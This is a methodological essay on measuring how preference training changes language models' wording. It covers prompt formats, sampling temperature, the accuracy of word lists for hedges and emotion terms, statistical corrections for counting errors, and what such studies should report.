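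Models do pick up the style of the person they are talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took existing dialogues between people and had eight base–instruct pairs from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families replace one of the speakers. All the models received the same instruction to continue the conversation. For features such as pronouns, the researchers scored the similarity between a reply and the message before it as

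1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the feature's rates in the two texts. If pronouns make up 10% of the message and 6% of the reply, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. On most measures, the models' replies resembled the preceding message more than randomly chosen replies did. Base models generally adapted more than instruct models, although instruct models more often repeated names from the previous message.

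Part of the base models' advantage may come from coincidental matches rather than adaptation. Blevins and colleagues point out that the largest Llama base model used few quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", whether or not the other speaker had just used one. Most messages in the dialogues contained none either, so the model often matched the other speaker anyway.

If base models adapt to users' style more than instruct models do, any estimate of what training did depends on that style. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model's hedging rate rises from 2 when users don't hedge to 7 when they hedge heavily, while its instruct version's rate rises only from 4 to 6. Training would appear to double the hedging rate with users who don't hedge, but reduce it with users who hedge heavily. Test questions that all share one tone wouldn't reveal this difference.

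Comparisons between models that receive the same prompt can be reliable even when the prompt affects the results. Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of their prompts for spoken conversation. The models' distances from human speech changed, but their ranking stayed the same, and the distances under different prompts were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.985). However, all seven were instruct models. The distance also combined 67 features, so the rate of a single marker could still depend on the prompt.

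### Temperature

Once a prompt is fixed, the sampling settings determine how the model's probabilities become words. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where pᵢ is the model's own probability for that token and the sum covers all tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding.

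In another invented example, a model can write either "may cause" or "causes" next, and training raises the probability of the hedged "may cause" from 45% to 55%.

| Temperature | Hedged before training | Hedged after training | Apparent rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Greedy decoding overstates the most common wording, and here it turns a small change in probability into a complete reversal. It can also hide a large change. If training had raised the probability of hedging from 55% to 95%, the model would have hedged every time at temperature 0, both before and after training. In real text the probabilities vary from sentence to sentence, so the greedy hedge rate depends on how often a hedge is the most likely choice, not on how likely hedges are overall. The same applies to the overused words Juzek and colleagues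 found in PubMed continuations, since they used greedy decoding.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues a text without a chat format, matched the style of human texts in English very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. Testing only one of these settings would have placed the model among either the best imitators of human style or the worst.

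That was an exception, though. The same study found no systematic effect of temperature, and a model usually had similar profiles at temperatures 0 and 1. When van Nuenen repeated the rewriting experiment with 50 stories at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1, the pattern of changes across markers was almost the same, with correlations above 0.96. These correlations show that the same markers changed most at each temperature, but they would be just as high if every change had doubled in size from one temperature to another.

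*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result for distinguishing Llama 3.1 8B's text from human writing. Variety of vocabulary was the most useful feature at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The importance of other features changed, and the classifier became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose. Broad descriptions of a model's style therefore seem fairly robust to temperature, but the rates of individual markers may not be.

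Equal temperatures also don't make two models equally random. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that later training greatly narrows a model's choice of next tokens. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is 0 if the model is certain of one. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), a base model had a mean entropy of 1.48, compared with 0.96 for its aligned version. A base model therefore usually has more unlikely wording to lose when the temperature falls, so the measured effect of training may depend on the temperature researchers choose for both models.

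Temperature 1 is the better main setting for comparing a base model with its RLHF version, because the RLHF objective applies to the model's own probabilities, and only sampling at 1 reproduces them. Lowering the base model's temperature until both models are equally random would remove part of what training changed. Results at lower temperatures are still useful for predicting what readers will see in a product that uses those temperatures.

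Many studies also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, as in the experiments by Maczan and by Peeperkorn and colleagues, the model chooses only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A word with a probability of 1% may fall outside that group and never appear. If training raises its probability to 4% and it enters the group, the word will seem new, even though the base model could have produced it without top-p sampling. Rare markers such as "delve" are the most prone to this error.

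### Rules about repetition and length

At temperature 0, a model can fall into a loop. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* excluded some models at that setting because they repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely. If a looping sentence has ten words and one of them is "may", the hedge rate approaches 100 per 1,000 words, regardless of how often the model hedges in other texts.

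Juzek and colleagues prevented such loops with a rule against repeating any sequence of four tokens. Most single-word markers can still recur under this rule, but a phrase of four or more tokens, such as "it is important to", can occur only once per text. If a base model would have used the phrase once and an instruct model three times, both then get the same count. The rule also affects the models unequally, since it changes more of the text from a model that repeats itself often.

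Setting a minimum length can itself affect a model's wording. Software enforces the minimum by blocking the end-of-text token until the model has written enough. Suppose an instruct model would finish a scientific abstract after 80 tokens but has to write 120. Having already stated the conclusion, it may go on to discuss future research and possible applications, where "could" is common. This might explain part of the rise in "could" in the PubMed continuations, which ran from 120 to 200 tokens, but nobody has tested it.

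Instructions about length raise the same problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* asked the instruct models for at least five thousand words, while the base models simply continued the text. Blevins and colleagues set an upper limit, stopping replies after 40 tokens. This suited short dialogues but would cut off most closing offers of help in an ordinary chatbot answer. Even without such rules, answer length complicates counting.

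### A design that would identify the effect

To isolate preference training, researchers could compare the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model, which both accept the chat template. They would need the base model only to measure how much of the style existed before SFT. Each checkpoint should answer the same questions under every combination of prompt format and temperature, with several random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random sampling, so different seeds normally give different answers.

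Three prompt formats would cover the main possibilities: the chat template, a written dialogue and plain text to continue. The questions should span several topics and include both blunt and tentative phrasing. Each of the two checkpoints would answer 100 questions in every format, using ten seeds at each of the temperatures 0.5 and 1, and answering once at 0, where the seed makes no difference. That makes 21 answers per question in each format, or 2 × 3 × 100 × 21 = 12,600 in total.

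More seeds can't make up for too few questions. Suppose the effect of training on the hedge rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5, and chance differences between answers have a standard deviation of 10. With Q questions and R seeds, the standard error of the average effect is

√(25/Q + 100/(QR))

With 10 questions and 100 seeds this is 1.6, and with 100 questions and 10 seeds it is 0.6, although both designs need 1,000 answers. The ten self-description prompts in Maczan's study are few by this standard.

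A mixed model can analyse all the answers together. Like a random-effects meta-analysis, it estimates average effects and how far individual cases, here the questions, depart from them. For marker counts, it could take the form

ln(expected markers) = ln(words) + α + β·D + γ·format + δ·temperature + interactions + u_q + v_q·D

Here D is 1 for the DPO checkpoint and 0 for the SFT checkpoint. The term u_q lets the marker rate vary by question, and v_q lets the effect of DPO vary by question. A similar pair of terms can account for differences between topics. The interactions show whether the effect of DPO changes with the format or temperature. At the reference format and temperature, exp(β) is the ratio of the DPO marker rate to the SFT marker rate for a typical question, so a value of 0.8 would mean that DPO cut the rate by 20%.

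This analysis would show that the DPO stage changed the wording, but not which property of the preference data was responsible. Identifying that property requires new training runs that start from the same SFT checkpoint and differ only in their preference data. To study hedging, researchers could train some copies on the original pairs and others on pairs edited so that both answers contain the same number of hedges. They could train a third group on the original pairs with the "better" label assigned at random, to measure how much the training procedure changes the wording when the preferences carry no information.

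Each dataset would need several training runs, since even two runs on identical data can produce models that write differently. The mixed-effects model would then need a random effect for each run, because thousands of answers from one trained model still represent only one run.

If hedging falls after training on the original pairs but not on the edited ones, the likely cause is the difference in hedges between preferred and rejected answers. If it falls equally after training on either set but does not fall after training on random labels, the cause is probably something else that the preferences reward, such as shorter answers or greater confidence.

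## How far word lists can be trusted

Even a study that separates the effect of training from the effects of prompts and temperature depends on accurate marker counts. If a word list produces more counting errors in an instruct model's text than in its base model's, the estimated effect of training will be wrong, and collecting more answers won't correct the error.

Recall and precision describe a word list's accuracy. For a hedge list, recall is the share of real hedges that it finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are real hedges. Measuring either requires someone to read the text and judge which expressions are hedges.

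### Where the lists come from

Most of the lists are older than chat models, and researchers made them for other kinds of text. Hyland worked on academic writing, where "may" usually weakens a claim and seldom expresses permission. LIWC began in psychology, after James Pennebaker found research assistants' judgements of people's essays unreliable and turned to a program that counted emotion words. Politeness lists contain words and phrases that soften a request or show respect, such as "please" and "could you". Biber's features are mostly grammatical, so a program has to analyse each sentence's structure before it can count them.

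*Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) tested LIWC's emotion words on 1,000 Facebook posts. Three people judged whether the matched word contributed to the emotion in its sentence. By majority vote, precision was 67.9% for positive emotion and 72.8% for negative. The standard was lenient, since even "Happy New Year" counted as positive emotion. All three judges agreed on 74% of the posts, compared with 34% expected by chance. An earlier study it cites found precision of only 31% and recall of 88% in an online support group for breast cancer. Different standards of judgement may explain part of the gap, but LIWC's precision on one kind of text evidently can't be assumed to hold for another.

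The most frequent positive-emotion terms in the Facebook posts included "well", "please", "hope" and "thank". A chatbot's stock phrases, such as "as well as", "please note" and "I hope this helps", would match these terms and could raise its score for positive emotion.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on hedge and booster lists for model-written text. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the less confident versions 13.6 and the more confident ones 0.8. Boosters moved in the opposite direction. The counts therefore respond to a large, deliberate change in style, but they don't measure the lists' precision or recall. The instructions also asked for changes in hedging and boosting, which probably led Claude to use the words that such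 lists contain. Even so, in one less confident passage Claude changed "preserving" the content to "seeking to preserve" it, a hedge that few lists would include.

The scores for detecting Biber's features are much higher. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends his 67 features to 96 and trains a neural network to detect them quickly. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 to 0.98. This score measures how well the network imitates the researchers' own rule-based program, because that program supplied the answers it was tested against. If a rule mislabels a construction, the network learns to mislabel it too.

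### Typical errors

The sentences in this table are invented. The middle column shows what a simple list would probably count.

| Sentence | Match | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|
| "You may take two books home." | "may", as a hedge | Gives permission |
| "Could you paste the error message here?" | "could", as a hedge | Makes a polite request |
| "'I never learned to swim,' said the ferryman." | "I", as the model's reference to itself | Quotes a character |
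| "Feel free to cut the last paragraph." | "feel", as an emotion word | Gives permission |
| "Nobody could have done more for her." | "could", as a hedge | Comforts the reader |

The last sentence would match a hedge list even though it doesn't hedge. It would probably also fail to match an empathy list, despite being comforting, because none of its words is especially warm on its own.

Part-of-speech tags remove some errors. They distinguish the verb "may" from the month, but not "may" expressing permission from "may" expressing doubt. Rules about negation can help with emotion words, since "not happy" doesn't express happiness, but they can introduce errors with hedges. "It doesn't seem to be the battery" is a tentative claim, yet the moral-judgement study's rule would discard "seem" because of the negation just before it.

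Another remedy is to drop ambiguous words from the list. More than half of the roughly 100 errors that Schwartz and colleagues classified came from words with several senses or parts of speech, such as "play" in a post about a theatre performance. Removing the most ambiguous words raised precision but lost some real expressions of emotion. That loss is reasonable to accept with millions of posts, but riskier when comparing training stages, because the ambiguous words include "may" and "could", which are among the hedges whose use seems to change.

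Lists also go out of date. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) tracked wording in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints up to April 2026. "Delve" and "insight" became more common after ChatGPT's release and then receded, while "across" kept rising. The study doesn't identify which abstracts involved AI, and some writers may have learned to avoid "delve". Developers can also make their models avoid such words, so a newer model could look more human on a list based on the chatbots of 2023 only because it avoids the best-known words.

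### When the error rates differ between models

Later training can change how often a word list is wrong, even when the style it is supposed to measure stays the same. Assistants address a reader, so they have more occasion to write "you may", "could you" and "feel free". Base models more often write stories in which a character says "I". These differences can distort comparisons between models, which would still be roughly right if a list made the same errors with every model.

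Suppose that 10% of sentences really hedge in both models:

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that really hedge | 10% | 10% |
| Share of these that the list finds (recall) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other sentences wrongly flagged | 2% | 6% |
| Measured rate | 9.8% | 13.4% |

The measured rate is 37% higher for the instruct model, although the two models hedge equally often. It is the sum of the hedges found and the false matches:

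measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

For the instruct model this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.134. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The result is (0.134 − 0.06) / (0.8 − 0.06) = 0.10 for the instruct model and (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02) = 0.10 for the base model, so the false rise disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on a human-labelled sample.

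The sample must cover both models. If researchers measured the error rates only on the base model's text and applied them to both models, the instruct model's corrected rate would be (0.134 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 14.6%. The false rise would be 46%, larger than with no correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens in practice. The study concerns model judges that mark answers right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no detector. It measures a judge's quality by J, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In that subject, using a shared correction in one comparison led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In simulations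 with a large enough gap in J, a shared correction also did worse than the raw rates.

Fiedler advises researchers to compare J between models before using the same correction for both, but cautions that similar values aren't enough to justify it. In the hedge example, if the instruct model's recall were 84%, its J would be 0.78, the same as the base model's. Yet correcting the instruct model's result with the base model's error rates would still turn a true rate of 10% into an estimate of 15.1%. Researchers therefore need to report recall and the false-positive rate separately.

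To measure a word list's error rates, people have to code many sentences. With 100 non-hedging sentences from each model, the difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 6% would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With 500 from each model, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The false-positive rate matters more than recall when hedges are rare. For the instruct model, an error of one point in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected hedging rate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in recall shifts it by 0.14.

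Many studies count matches per 1,000 words, not sentences. In that case the correction is

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

With 5 matches per 1,000 words, a precision of 70% and a recall of 80%, the corrected rate is about 4.4 hedges per 1,000 words. Precision also has to be measured on the text under study, because it depends on how common real hedges are as well as on the list. In the worked example, precision is 82% for the base model and 60% for the instruct model.

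### Answer length

Some studies count the answers that contain a marker, which makes longer answers look richer in it. If hedges occur at random at a rate of 2 per 1,000 words, the probability that an answer of n words contains at least one is

1 − exp(−0.002 × n)

At that rate, 18% of 100-word answers and 55% of 400-word answers would contain a hedge. Training that only lengthened answers from 100 to 400 words would about triple the share with a hedge.

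The number of hedges per word and the share of answers that contain a hedge can move in opposite directions. If the rate halved from 2 to 1 per 1,000 words while answers grew from 100 to 400 words, the share of answers with a hedge would rise from 18% to 33%. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore mislead.

Dividing by length doesn't suit every marker either. An assistant usually writes "I hope this helps" once, at the end. If every answer ends that way, the rate is 10 per 1,000 words in 100-word answers and 2.5 in 400-word answers, an apparent fall of 75%. It is better to count praise at the start and offers of help at the end per answer, and hedges per word. In the previous section's mixed model, marker counts are assumed to be proportional to length. Researchers can test this by estimating a coefficient for ln(words), which should be near 1 for markers that accumulate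 with length and near 0 for those that occur once per answer.

Rates per word are unstable in short answers, so Alkiek and colleagues also offer a measure that divides the text into 100-token stretches and gives the share that contain a feature. A feature found in two of five stretches scores 0.4, whether it occurs twice or ten times in total. The 50-word windows in the PubMed studies work in much the same way.

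### Combined lists and the facilitation study

*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a combined word list can obscure. The study used 199 remarks by people playing the project manager in staged meetings about designing a remote control. For each remark, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received the preceding five turns and wrote its own. One measure was the share of words that appeared on a list of empathy and hedging terms.

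The people scored higher on this measure (p = 0.004, with a threshold of 0.010 adjusted for five tests). The separate counts show a different pattern. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in words | 23.5 | 38.5 |
| Hedge matches | 116 | 94 |
| Empathy matches | 3 | 30 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 24.8 | 12.3 |
| Empathy terms per 1,000 words | 0.6 | 3.9 |

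People used hedges at twice Llama's rate, but Llama used empathy terms at about six times the human rate. Three matches are too few for a precise ratio, but the direction is clearly opposite to that of the combined score. Khan and colleagues rightly interpret the score as a difference in hedging, not empathy.

When the test was repeated on the 73 pairs with similar lengths, the difference no longer met the significance threshold (p = 0.048). The smaller sample is a more likely reason than the control for length, because the effect size rose slightly, from 0.203 to 0.231.

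The selection of human remarks is a bigger concern. A remark qualified for the study if it was a question, contained a phrase such as "how might", or was long enough and contained a modal verb. The modal verbs "might" and "could" are on most hedge lists, so this filter may have raised the human hedge rate, and it wasn't applied to Llama's remarks. The study also has no base model, so it can't show whether training reduced Llama's hedging.

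### Zero counts

Surprisingly, none of the 13 models in Mahapatra's results began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", and the average ratio for "It's worth noting" was zero.

For 11 of the 13 models, the zero published for "It's worth noting" doesn't establish that the model avoided the phrase. The baseline for those models was a sample from the Pile in which the phrase never occurred, so calculating a ratio would require dividing by zero.

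"Certainly" did start sentences in the Pile sample, at a rate that implies about 72 cases in 30 million tokens. At that rate, the models' 13,000 texts would contain about nine cases if they averaged 300 tokens, the length given in a separate speed test. The models may really have avoided the word, since all 15 prompts asked for expository writing and the Pile also contains conversation. But chat models sometimes open an answer with "Certainly!", and a pattern that requires a comma after the word, or a full stop before it, would miss those cases.

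A quick check would be to run the program on sentences with known answers, including "Certainly!" at the very start of a text and "It's worth noting" with both straight and curly apostrophes. If the program finds them all, the next step is to try conversational prompts. Mahapatra instead reports running the program twice on the same documents, a week apart, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.999. A fixed program should give identical results both times, and it would repeat any mistake.

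The study's hedge list also leaves out "may", though it includes "might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps" and "maybe". If later training replaced "may" with "could", the measured rate of hedging would rise even if the model hedged no more than before.

### What cleaning removes

A count can also miss a style because cleaning removed it from the texts first. When Juzek and colleagues cleaned the PubMed texts, they removed chat remarks and first-person comments but kept "we", "our" and "us". In a scientific abstract, "we" normally means the research team, so counting the remaining words is a poor way to measure the "we" that includes the reader.

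Human abstracts rarely contain chat remarks, so the same deletion rules may have removed far more from the instruct models' texts. But the researchers kept a record of the deletions, which could serve as data on relational and first-person wording.

Filters on whole answers have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues rejected any reply that contained any of a set of phrases such as "as an ai" and "i cannot". Anyone who used their data to study how models describe themselves would find none of these phrases, however often Llama tends to write them.

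### Classifiers, model judges and probability scores

A trained classifier can use the rest of the sentence to tell permission from doubt, but it depends on its training examples. Khan and colleagues trained one on 197 artificial examples to recognise directive remarks. On 100 real remarks from the meetings, its agreement with human judgement was κ = −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because it did no better than chance, they excluded it from their main tests. A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction. If all its warm examples came from chat models, it might learn to recognise the layout or vocabulary of chat models instead of warmth.

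Language models used as judges can recognise warmth that no word list would catch, such as "Nobody could have done more for her." But their judgements may differ from people's. In the experiment with deliberately cold assistants, the judge's human-likeness scores correlated only moderately with human ratings. A judge can also be much more accurate with one model's answers than with another's, as the gap in J on biology questions shows.

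A judge's opinion of one quality can affect its rating of another. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six language models review the rewritten papers, the models systematically favoured the confident versions, although the rewriting was meant to preserve the scientific content. A judge that rates warmth might also score a confident reply higher than an equally warm but hesitant one. Most such judges have also had preference training, and could treat the style it produces as normal.

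Probability-based scores such as HumT don't produce matched words or phrases that a reader can check. Because HumT uses only the opening of a text, it can't detect an offer of help at the end of a long answer. Its probabilities come from GPT-2 and may also be inaccurate for phrases that became common after GPT-2 was trained.

All these methods still need a sample that people have coded, but researchers can combine that sample with automatic counts. One method, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

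human rate in the sample + λ × (automatic rate in all the text − automatic rate in the sample)

where λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find hedges in 11% of 500 coded sentences and the list flags 14% of the same sentences, but only 13.4% of everything the model wrote. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 11 + 0.5 × (13.4 − 14) = 10.7%. A poor list adds little information, but it can't wreck the estimate, because the formula doesn't divide by J. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained fairly stable where the shared correction failed. It requires coded sentences from every model in the comparison.

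### What a study should report

- The complete word list and the matching rules, including the treatment of capital letters, apostrophes, word stems and negation.
- A test on sentences with known answers, covering every marker in the forms that models actually write.
- Recall, precision and the false-positive rate for each checkpoint and prompt format. At least two people should code the sentences without knowing which model wrote them, and the study should report how often they agree. The sample must include sentences that the list didn't flag, since matches alone can't reveal what it missed.
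- The raw and corrected rates, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates.
- Separate counts for each word, and the overall result without the most frequent one.
- The length of the answers, the rate per 1,000 words and the share of answers with at least one match.
- Everything that cleaning or filtering removed, by model.
- The original outputs, so that other researchers can apply a different list.
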